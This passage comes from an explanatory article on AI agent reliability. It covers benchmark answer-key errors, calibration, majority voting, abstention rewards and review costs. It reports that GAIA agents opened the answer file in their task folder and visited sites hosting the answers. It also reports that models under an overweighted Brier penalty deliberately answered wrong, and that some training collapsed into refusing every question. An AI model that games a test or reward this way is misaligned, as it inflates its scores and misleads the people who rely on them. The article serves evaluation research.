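| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Brier-based score | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The agent is perfectly calibrated, but the faulty tasks make it look overconfident by 19 percentage points. They also make it look more consistent, because it fails them on every run. Its robustness ratio doesn't change, because the faulty tasks reduce accuracy by the same proportion before and after rewording.

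The Princeton results fit this pattern. On the verified tasks, accuracy rose for every agent and predictability improved more than any other dimension, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key produces very stable failures, so researchers who check a benchmark only for stable results could miss its errors. Hardy and colleagues' data include all 50 airline tasks, so some of the stable differences between tasks in their analysis may come from faulty keys.

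### Leaked answers and broken tools

GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could sometimes find the answers. When the Princeton researchers audited their scaffold, they found the three leaks mentioned earlier:

- **The task file.** The scaffold gave the agent only the question, but the file that contained the question also held the answer, and the agent could open the folder where the file was stored.
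- **File paths.** The paths to attached documents included GAIA's name, which told the agent that it was taking a well-known test.
- **Public copies.** Agents often went straight to websites that hosted the answer file. The scaffold couldn't simply cut off the internet, because many GAIA tasks require web browsing.

They removed the answers from the task files, removed GAIA's name from the paths, and blocked common websites that host the benchmark. Leaked answers should affect the final results much less, although agents may still find copies of the benchmark on other sites.

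An agent that looks up a leaked answer gets the question right, is likely to get it right again on the next run, and has good reason to be confident. Leaks can therefore raise accuracy, consistency and predictability together and make the three look more closely related than they are.

The audit also found that the agent failed every task involving an .xlsx spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked the necessary software. These failures happen on every run, so they lower accuracy but raise outcome consistency, as a faulty answer key does. Installing the missing software would make the agent more accurate but might lower its consistency score.

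### Judges, settings and small samples

The safety scores depend on GPT-4o, which is older than 13 of the 15 models it judged. The PREreview reviewer pointed out that it is circular to use one AI system to assess the harm done by another when nobody has established how reliable the first one is. Rabanser and colleagues leave human checks to future work.

The best agent has a compliance score of 0.99, so GPT-4o can't have wrongly reported violations in more than about 1% of that agent's runs. The published scores put no similar limit on the violations it missed. If it missed half of them, a typical agent would break rules in about 12% of its runs instead of 6%. The ranking of agents would stay the same if GPT-4o missed the same share for each, but it could change if GPT-4o missed a larger share for more capable models.

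A model's consistency score depends partly on temperature, a setting that the user can change. Rabanser and colleagues describe temperature as a way to trade consistency against creativity, and they set it to zero wherever they could. A company that runs the same model at a higher temperature should measure its consistency again.

Finally, τ-bench has only 26 tasks. If an agent solves 60% of them and always gets the same result on each, the 95% margin of error is about ±19 points. Running the tasks five times doesn't reduce this margin, because the repeats give the same results. On GAIA's 165 tasks, the margin is about ±7.5 points. The tracker appears to weight the two benchmarks equally, so τ-bench's uncertainty has a large effect on the combined scores.

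Testing every agent on the same tasks makes comparisons more precise, but with only 26 tasks, a lead can still be due to chance. Suppose two steady agents get the same result on 19 tasks, and of the other seven, one agent solves five and the other solves two. The first agent leads by 11.5 percentage points, but if the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 45% of the time. More τ-bench tasks would help. Hardy and colleagues found that extra tasks barely improve rankings of models across scaffolds, but this comparison is between two agents in the same scaffold.

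## Has reliability kept pace with benchmark performance?

Agents that solve more tasks tend to have higher reliability scores, but that correlation doesn't show whether reliability has improved as fast as accuracy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find out, using language models without tools. The study tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BigScience's BLOOM series.

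Developers make a model larger by adding parameters (the numbers it learns in training), data and computing power. They make it more instructable by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models exist both with and without this further training, so comparing the two versions of each model can separate the effect of the further training from the effect of size.

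They used five sets of questions: addition with numbers of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the largest city within a given distance of another, multiple-choice science, and text-editing tasks such as rescheduling an agenda. They put each question in 15 wordings at temperature zero and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which includes refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question.

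### Difficulty, avoidance and wording

People can work around a model's errors if they can predict where the errors will occur. Zhou and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how hard questions were, then checked whether each model's failures matched the ratings. A model would get a perfect score for agreement if it solved every question up to some level of difficulty and none above it.

Human expectations of difficulty were a useful guide to accuracy, which fell as questions got harder. But almost no model had a range of easy questions that it always got right. The main exception was GPT-4 in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions.

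The instructable models avoided fewer questions than the raw models, which can produce more wrong answers even as accuracy improves. Suppose a raw model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, and an instructable version answers 50 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. Accuracy rises by 30 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers more than doubles. Zhou and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in all three series. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question, and none of the models became much more likely to avoid questions as difficulty increased.

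This comparison makes the raw models look better than they were. Much of their avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it did not come from detecting questions they couldn't answer. Still, such text is less likely to mislead a user than a plausible wrong answer.

Stability under rewording improved. Zhou and colleagues measured it with two randomly chosen wordings of a question:

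stability = ½ × [P(correct on the second | correct on the first) + P(not correct on the second | not correct on the first)]

A model with the same chance of success on every question and wording scores 0.5, whatever its accuracy, and a model whose results never depend on the wording scores 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the measure equals the adjusted consistency in the previous section, with different wordings in place of repeated runs. Higher accuracy alone can't raise the score, so the instructable models had become more stable across wordings. The claim in the paper's title therefore depends on its findings about difficulty and avoidance.

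### Do reasoning models still fail easy questions?

Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models that use tools. They later posted dozens of examples in which newer models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, made the same kinds of mistakes. They call the examples anecdotal, and hand-picked examples can't show how common such mistakes are.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Google DeepMind, 2025) offers more systematic evidence. It tests models on simple, program-generated tasks in counting, logic and travel planning, with adjustable settings such as text length. Leading reasoning models consistently failed some of these tasks, even when they could solve problems that required the same logic but were described differently. The causes included shortcuts, errors in intermediate steps and difficulty with long texts.

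A long counting task needs no expertise but gives a model many chances to make a mistake, so a task that is easy for people can be hard for a model. People who know this can allow for it. In some fields, human and model difficulty already match fairly well. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated on those that required probabilistic reasoning or involved changing scientific knowledge. Models from different developers also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not have exposed those errors.

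The evidence on avoidance is thinner. *SheetMind* (2025) tested an agent on 221 spreadsheet tasks with three OpenAI models. A run that never finishes is a visible failure, while a wrong value in a cell can go unnoticed:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that never finish | 59% | 42% | 30% |
| Share of failures with wrong values | 24% | 28% | 34% |
| Number of tasks with wrong values | about 30 | 26 | about 29 |

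As the models improved, visible failures became rarer, but the number of tasks with wrong values hardly changed. Wrong values therefore made up a growing share of the failures. This looks like the shift that Zhou and colleagues found, but it reflects a lack of progress on hidden errors rather than a decline. A user of GPT-5 gets about as many unnoticed errors as a user of GPT-3.5 and far more finished work.

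### Mistakes behind faulty answer keys

Researchers usually abandon a benchmark once the best models score around 95% on it, assuming that the remaining errors come from faulty questions. Vendrow et al. (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using 15 older benchmarks of skills such as arithmetic, logic and reading. They inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong, then corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

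Some of the errors that models appear to make on benchmarks come from faulty questions or wrong answer keys. Researchers checked a sample of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, removing 27 questions and correcting three answers. This reduced the average model's errors from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors there were real.

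Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, apart from the simplest arithmetic. Some mistakes followed a pattern. For example, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 students need exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

More capable models nevertheless made fewer mistakes, and most later versions improved on earlier ones:

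| Earlier version | Average error rate | Later version | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.55% |
| o1-preview | 2.49% | o1, medium effort | 1.27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 1.83% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 1.08% |
| GPT-4o (August) | 2.40% | GPT-4o (November) | 2.48% |

o1 at high effort had the lowest error rate, 0.75%, and made no errors on ten of the 15 benchmarks. But a model that answers 150 questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 2% (the upper 95% confidence limit), because 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

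The results of Vendrow and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Vendrow and colleagues counted how often models were wrong on easy questions, and that rate fell. Zhou and colleagues tested whether any range of questions was free of errors and whether models avoided questions they couldn't answer. Both studies found very few areas where a user could stop checking the model's answers.

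Models have since become much better at easy questions, but the problem hasn't disappeared. On Humanity's First Exam, the best models of late 2026 answer 96% to 98% of prompts correctly, yet some still miss almost a fifth of the families of related questions.

### The Princeton trend

Rabanser and colleagues compared reliability with accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar scores, and the researchers conclude that the problem affects the whole industry.

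The result held after a substantial revision. The preprint covered 14 models over 18 months. For the final version, the researchers corrected the consistency formula, closed the GAIA leaks and added newer models. According to Princeton University, the newer models were all noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

That comparison is more convincing than the overall trend line. The 15 models include small, cheap ones as well as flagships, so a trend line through all of them by release date mixes the effects of time and size. Comparing a model with its own predecessor largely avoids this problem, but it leaves very few comparisons.

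Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability improved more on τ-bench because it is a closed world with a fixed set of tools, while GAIA requires agents to use the open web. When a τ-bench request is reworded, it still leads to one of a few valid sequences of actions, and most of the best models lost little accuracy. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and several models lost considerable accuracy. If this explanation is right, τ-bench overstates progress for agents that work on the open web. τ-bench also has only 26 tasks, so the gains there are less certain than the lack of gains on GAIA.

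The appendix lists predictability and safety on τ-bench and robustness on GAIA as exceptions to the stagnation. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models but had no clear advantage in predictability on GAIA or consistency on τ-bench.

### Choosing a fair scale

Comparing gains in accuracy and reliability directly favors accuracy, because reliability has less room to rise. The least accurate agent on Princeton University's tracker has an accuracy of 0.17 and a reliability score of 0.69, so its accuracy could rise by 0.83 but its reliability by only 0.31.

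A fairer comparison uses how far each score falls short of 1. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves that gap, and so does going from 0.98 to 0.99. The table compares the average scores of the five least accurate and five most accurate agents on the tracker, so it shows how reliability differs with accuracy, not how fast it improves each year.

| Measure | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents | Reduction in shortfall |
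|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.85 | 0.97 | 79% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 | 69% |
| **Accuracy** | **0.33** | **0.77** | **66%** |
| Brier-based score | 0.57 | 0.81 | 57% |
| **Overall reliability** | **0.73** | **0.85** | **44%** |
| Outcome consistency | 0.71 | 0.81 | 35% |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 27% |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 18% |
| Trajectory consistency, order of actions | 0.69 | 0.71 | 6% |

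Accuracy is 0.44 points higher in the stronger group and reliability is 0.12 points higher, a ratio of almost four to one. The ratio is less than two to one when measured by shortfall, since the accuracy shortfall has halved about 1.5 times and the reliability shortfall about 0.85 times. A line fitted through all 15 agents gives a similar result, with the reliability shortfall falling by about 31% each time the accuracy shortfall halves.

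Reliability therefore still lags on the fairer scale, but by about half as much as in the raw scores. Part of reliability's gain also comes directly from accuracy, through the Brier-based score. If the overall score included only consistency and robustness, its shortfall would fall by 29% instead of 44%.

A reliability score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that an agent is 70% of the way to being dependable. An agent that reported 50% confidence on every task would have a Brier-based score of 0.75, even though its confidence wouldn't help predict which tasks it gets right. Nine of the 15 agents score lower.

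The choice of scale matters even more for forecasts. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. They therefore don't believe that agents will reach 100% in three years, as a linear trend would imply.

The two views imply very different outcomes even if progress starts at the same rate. If the trend is linear and closes the gap in three years, a third of the gap disappears in the first year. If each later year instead removed a third of what was left, 30% of the gap would remain after three years, and reducing it to a tenth would take almost six years in total. Two years of data on 15 models aren't enough to tell which view is right, and progress could also speed up or stall.

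### Progress by dimension

Safety and calibration have kept pace best. The five most accurate agents break rules in about 3% of runs, compared with 15% for the five least accurate. Violations therefore fall faster than failures as accuracy rises, although the two partly overlap. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers train for both safety and calibration.

Outcome consistency and discrimination have improved much less. The consistency metric's bias towards weak agents may hide some progress, but it doesn't explain the smaller improvement in discrimination.

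The 80% time horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, so agents now reach both success rates on longer tasks. This doesn't show that reliability has kept pace, because an agent's 80% horizon can double while the agent remains just as erratic on tasks near its limit.

Newer models don't appear to be much more consistent across repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was about as consistent on ShellBench as the typical Princeton agent was on other tasks.

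*Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several that did excellently on one run failed outright on another. The researchers conclude that reliability between runs, not average accuracy, determined which models were usable. They also cite a re-evaluation in which, in 83% of cases, a single run ranked at least one pair of models in the wrong order, judged against the majority result of three runs.

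Greater ability can also cause another kind of failure. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles. Without reasoning, the model solved one. At the highest reasoning effort, it solved 81 (27%), but 35% of requests timed out or returned an error before the model could answer. About 42% of the answers it did return were correct.

Timeouts are an availability problem, which the Princeton metrics leave out, but users don't care whether the model or the server caused a missing answer. If better results depend on longer reasoning, and longer reasoning leads to more timeouts, accuracy on completed requests will overstate the accuracy users get. Some of the requests that timed out would probably have been answered wrongly anyway, since the model may spend longest on the hardest puzzles.

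### Does unreliability explain the slow economic effect?

In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the gap between ability and reliability is one of several possible reasons why agents had changed the economy only gradually despite their benchmark scores. They describe their findings as tentative.

The idea is plausible because someone has to check an unreliable agent's work. The employee in the earlier example needs 30 minutes to do a task and has an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If checking takes 5 minutes, checking every result and redoing the failures takes an average of 5 + 0.3 × 30 = 14 minutes, which saves 16. If checking takes 25 minutes, the average is 34 minutes, and the employee is better off without the agent.

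Now suppose the agent is just as accurate but always reports correctly whether it has succeeded. The employee no longer needs to check its work and redoes only the failures, which takes 9 minutes on average and saves 21. Better predictability therefore adds only 5 minutes to the saving where checks are quick, but it makes an otherwise useless agent worth using where checks are slow. If unreliability is limiting the use of agents, the effect should be greatest in work that takes almost as long to check as to do.

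The spread of coding assistants fits this account. Rabanser and colleagues note that these tools became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. Nobody does this for an unattended customer-service agent. But programming work is also already digital, automatic tests catch many errors, and programmers tend to adopt new software early. It is impossible to tell from one successful field which of these advantages mattered most.

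Rabanser and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The study counted invented facts, other inaccuracies and the burden of checking as unreliability. Higher accuracy alone would ease all three, so the result is evidence that the problem matters to people, but it doesn't show that consistency or predictability is the obstacle.

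Rabanser and colleagues mention some of the several rival explanations. Benchmark scores may exaggerate ability because models have seen the questions or answers before, which would make agents less capable than they appear as well as less reliable. Agents may also lack other abilities, and the UK AI Security Institute lists reliability as one of six barriers to artificial general intelligence. Even a dependable product faces obstacles in law, custom and the way companies organise their work.

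If unreliability is the main barrier to adoption, a more consistent and predictable agent should spread faster among similar companies than an equally accurate rival. If the main barrier is organisational or legal, the two should spread at about the same rate. The Princeton study doesn't measure adoption, so it can show that the gap exists but not how much it costs the economy.

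## Can reliability be improved separately from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues single out consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of research. Comparisons between agents do not easily show whether either can improve independently of accuracy, because models differ in many ways at once. A better test is to change one thing about a single model. If a reliability measure then rises while accuracy stays the same, the measure captures something other than accuracy.

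The batch-invariant kernels described earlier improve reliability separately from accuracy, since they make repeated runs identical without making a model better at its tasks. More reasoning effort is weaker evidence that the two can be separated, because it usually raises accuracy too. On Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions, it also helped far less with pictures than with text.

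### Majority voting

Majority voting runs a model several times on the same question and returns the most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2022. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer and a model gets it right on 80% of runs. With five votes, the majority is right whenever at least three votes are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The same sum for a question that the model gets right on 40% of runs gives 0.317.

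| | Right on one run | Right with five votes | Outcome consistency, one run | Outcome consistency, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question | 80% | 94% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Harder question | 40% | 32% | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Majority voting makes a model's answers more consistent, but it raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong. These effects can cancel exactly. If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest, taking the majority of five answers changes these chances to 84% and 16%. Accuracy stays at 50%, while outcome consistency rises from 0.16 to 0.45.

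Voting works better on hard questions when there are many possible wrong answers. If a model is right on 40% of runs and never gives the same wrong answer twice, the correct answer needs only two votes out of five to win, and the chance of getting at least two is 66%. But if its wrong runs all give the same answer, voting makes the model return that wrong answer more often.

Taking five votes uses five times as much computing as one run, and each additional vote helps less. The question with an 80% chance of a correct answer needs 13 votes to raise that chance above 99%. A program must also be able to tell which answers match, which is easy for a number and hard for a report. An agent can't repeat an irreversible action and vote on the results, but it could vote on what to do before acting.

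### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model that says "I don't know" is predictable in a useful way, but most benchmarks give no credit for this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such grading teaches models to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers as either right or wrong, and only the tenth could give any credit for admitting uncertainty.

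Suppose two models can correctly answer 60 questions out of 100 and would have a 25% chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and, on average, scores 70 and gives 30 wrong answers. A developer who picks models by score will pick the second.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself, along with these scores:

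- Right answer: 1
- "I don't know": 0
- Wrong answer: −t / (1 − t)

If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t) = (c − t) / (1 − t). This is positive only when c is above t, so the model should answer only then. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. With a 70% chance, the expected score is −0.2 and it should abstain. On the 100 questions above, the honest model still scores 60 and the guesser drops to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

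A company can work out t from its own costs. The employee in the earlier example needs 30 minutes to do a task and loses 100 minutes to an unnoticed failure. If nobody checks the agent's work, the expected loss from using the agent is also 30 minutes when its confidence is 0.7, so t should be 0.7.

Pan and colleagues go further, counting it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and then abstains or asks a person. This makes sense for a single decision, but a benchmark also needs to report the share of tasks completed. Otherwise, a model that abstains from everything would look perfect.

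### Rewarding honest confidence

The proposal by Kalai and colleagues concerns tests, but the same idea works in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted the Brier score:

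reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when it reports c = p, and that maximum is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They also tested the model on six datasets it had not trained on.

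| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other datasets, with Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the accuracies are almost equal but the confidence figures are very different. With the usual reward, the calibration error equals the error rate, 0.37, and the AUROC is no better than chance, as would happen if a model claimed certainty every time. The skill score from the earlier section, which removes the effect of accuracy, rises from about −0.59 to about 0.11.

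Recalibration alone couldn't have done this, because replacing every claim of certainty with 63% would remove the calibration error but leave the AUROC at 0.50. A separate model trained to detect the first one's mistakes came close on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. However, this approach requires running two large models, and its AUROC was only 0.58 on the other datasets.

The Brier reward has its own drawbacks. The model analyzed its uncertainty in writing before giving a figure, which raised the average response length from 92 tokens to 249. Without this analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09, so most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. On mathematics, a warm-up on 500 examples of such analysis gave the best calibration, but it lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the usual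 reward.

Better confidence scores can also improve voting. Suppose three runs give one answer with a confidence of 0.3 each, and two runs give another with 0.8 each. A plain vote picks the first answer. If each vote is weighted by its confidence, the second wins by 1.6 to 0.9. Averaged over seven datasets, weighted voting was more accurate than plain voting.

### Failing in order to look calibrated

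If the Brier penalty is too large, a model can get more reward on hard questions by deliberately answering wrong. With the penalty doubled, a model that reports its true chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a reward of 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 3B on their version of HotpotQA:

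| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, models trained with faulty rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

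A model that fails every task with zero confidence scores 1 on three of the Princeton metrics: outcome consistency, calibration and the Brier-based score. Nobody would choose it, because its accuracy is 0, but the problem is harder to notice in a model that gives up only on hard questions. That model's accuracy drops modestly and its calibration improves, but the failures it was supposed to warn about are still there.

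The harm depends on the data as well as the formula. The doubled penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to zero on another. A reward that mathematically should never favour a wrong answer still cut accuracy on the easier problems in the second set from 53% to 33%.

### Training a model to abstain

A model can learn to answer or abstain directly instead of reporting a figure. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with this reward can collapse into constant abstention. If a model starts out right 20% of the time, its expected reward for answering is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining earns more before the model has improved. Once the model abstains on every attempt, all attempts earn the same reward and it has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill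 Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' programme.

A fixed penalty also suits only one level of risk. Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt stated, but it behaved much the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training method, whereas other researchers suspected that one model lacks the capacity to serve all levels of risk.

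The standard method samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group where half the attempts are wrong and half abstain, each wrong answer gets a reward of −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9, while abstentions get 0 at both. After both steps, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions get +1 at either threshold, so the model doesn't learn that errors are penalized nine times as heavily at 0.9.

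He and colleagues removed the division. They also multiplied all the rewards by a factor that shrinks at high thresholds, to keep the largest penalties from dominating. The factor is the same for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile. They phased it in because applying it in full from the start left the model unable to tell thresholds apart.

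When the threshold was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, the trained model, Qwen3-4B, went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 26 to 10, but right answers also fell, from about 55 to 41. The model had learned when to answer, but its ability to answer had barely changed. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training.

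An accuracy of 81% is below the 90% set in the prompt. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, the model would have scored higher at that threshold by abstaining from every question. A larger model with 30 billion parameters missed its thresholds by only 0.1 percentage points on average across all questions, but by 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts. The good average would be little help to a user whose questions resemble that test.

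Other experiments also found that models trained to be more cautious gave fewer right answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), training that encouraged Qwen3-8B to express uncertainty instead of giving wrong answers raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted in PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 22.3% to 40.2%, but its overall accuracy fell slightly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that abstention rose and accuracy fell steadily as the reward for abstaining increased.

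The models in these experiments are small and mostly answer single questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) extends the approach to agents that search the web. Its reward for abstaining is larger on questions the agent is less likely to solve, and a penalty guards against collapse. Deciding whether to abstain is harder for an agent because it can abstain at any step, including after it has changed something.

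### What training does to repeated runs

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make repeated runs more alike even when that isn't the goal. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that this method trains a model to earn the highest average reward. When two answers are plausible, the model does that by giving the likelier one every time.

Suppose a model faces many questions with two plausible answers each, and the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. One version of the model picks the likelier answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time, while another version always picks the likelier answer.

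| | Picks in proportion | Always gives the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 5% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 96% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.04 | 1 |

Accuracy rises a little and pass^5 rises a lot, but pass@5 falls by more than a third. Whether that is a good trade depends on how easily someone can pick out the right answer.

Real training moves towards the right-hand column but doesn't reach it. When He and colleagues tracked the groups of answers during training, groups in which every attempt earned the same reward eventually became dominant. These groups include attempts that were all right, all wrong or all abstentions, so their growth doesn't show that the model was succeeding. The model also saw the same training questions several times, so the effect may be weaker on new ones.

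Losing variety matters most where there is no single right answer, as in brainstorming or fiction. Some trade-off between validity and variety may be unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Training can also reward consistency directly, for instance by comparing a model's answers to five wordings of the same question. Agreement alone is a poor target, because a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. One remedy is to reward the model only if all five answers are right. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on each wording would receive that reward on 33% of questions (0.8⁵), and one with a 90% chance would receive it on 59%, so small gains in stability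 would increase the reward substantially. But a weak model would rarely receive the reward, so it would have little to learn from.

Zhou and colleagues found that instructable models were more stable across different wordings of a prompt, which suggests that training can help. But that training aimed at following instructions in general, so the result doesn't show how much more stability would improve if training rewarded it.

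Confidence can also be inconsistent between runs. A model might give one answer with a confidence of 0.7 and a contradictory one on the next run with 0.6, although the probabilities of contradictory answers can't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues added up the confidence that their model gave to different answers to the same question. With the Brier reward, the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were often above 1, but closer to 1 than with the usual reward.

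### Checking and retrying

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and modify the software around it to check each result and have the agent try again after a failure. How much this helps depends on the check and on the kind of agent.

Suppose a check accepts 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones, independently each time. The steady agent and the erratic agent, which both have an accuracy of 60%, attempt 100 tasks. These are the expected results:

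| | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Flagged as failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, one attempt | 57 | 8 | 35 |
| Steady agent, up to three attempts | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Erratic agent, up to three attempts | 84 | 12 | 4 |

The check alone cuts unnoticed failures from 40 to 8 but also loses 3 right results. Retries then add 27 right results and 4 wrong ones for the erratic agent, but 3 right results and 12 wrong ones for the steady agent, because each retry of a task it can't do is another chance for a wrong result to get through. A developer therefore needs to know how consistent an agent is before deciding whether to let it retry.

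Many real checks are worse than this one. For example, the code reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' study were little better than chance. If a check accepts right and wrong results equally often, the erratic agent's accepted results are still 60% right, however many times it retries. Automatic tests are usually much better, but only for work that a program can test. A second copy of the same model is a risky checker because the two may well fail on the same tasks.

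Retries also make costs less predictable, since one task may take a single attempt and the next may take three. Pan and colleagues list unlimited retrying as a failure in itself. A failed attempt may already have sent an email or changed a booking, so a retry is safe only if the agent can undo its earlier steps or work in a copy until a result passes the check.

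## How reliable must a system be before it is used?

How reliable an agent needs to be depends mainly on who checks its work and how much harm a missed failure would do. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They argue that a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant, but that the same agent may be unacceptable for automation if nobody can predict which tasks it will fail.

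### What a missed failure costs

Suppose a success is worth V, a check costs K and an undetected failure costs L. The agent succeeds with probability p. A reviewer catches a share d of its failures, and a caught failure costs nothing beyond the check. The average value of a task is:

- Agent acting alone: pV − (1 − p)L
- Agent with a reviewer: pV − K − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

If a success is worth $10 and an undetected failure costs $500, an agent with a 90% success rate loses an average of $41 per task when it acts alone. If a reviewer checks every task for $2 each and catches every failure, the same agent earns an average of $7 per task.

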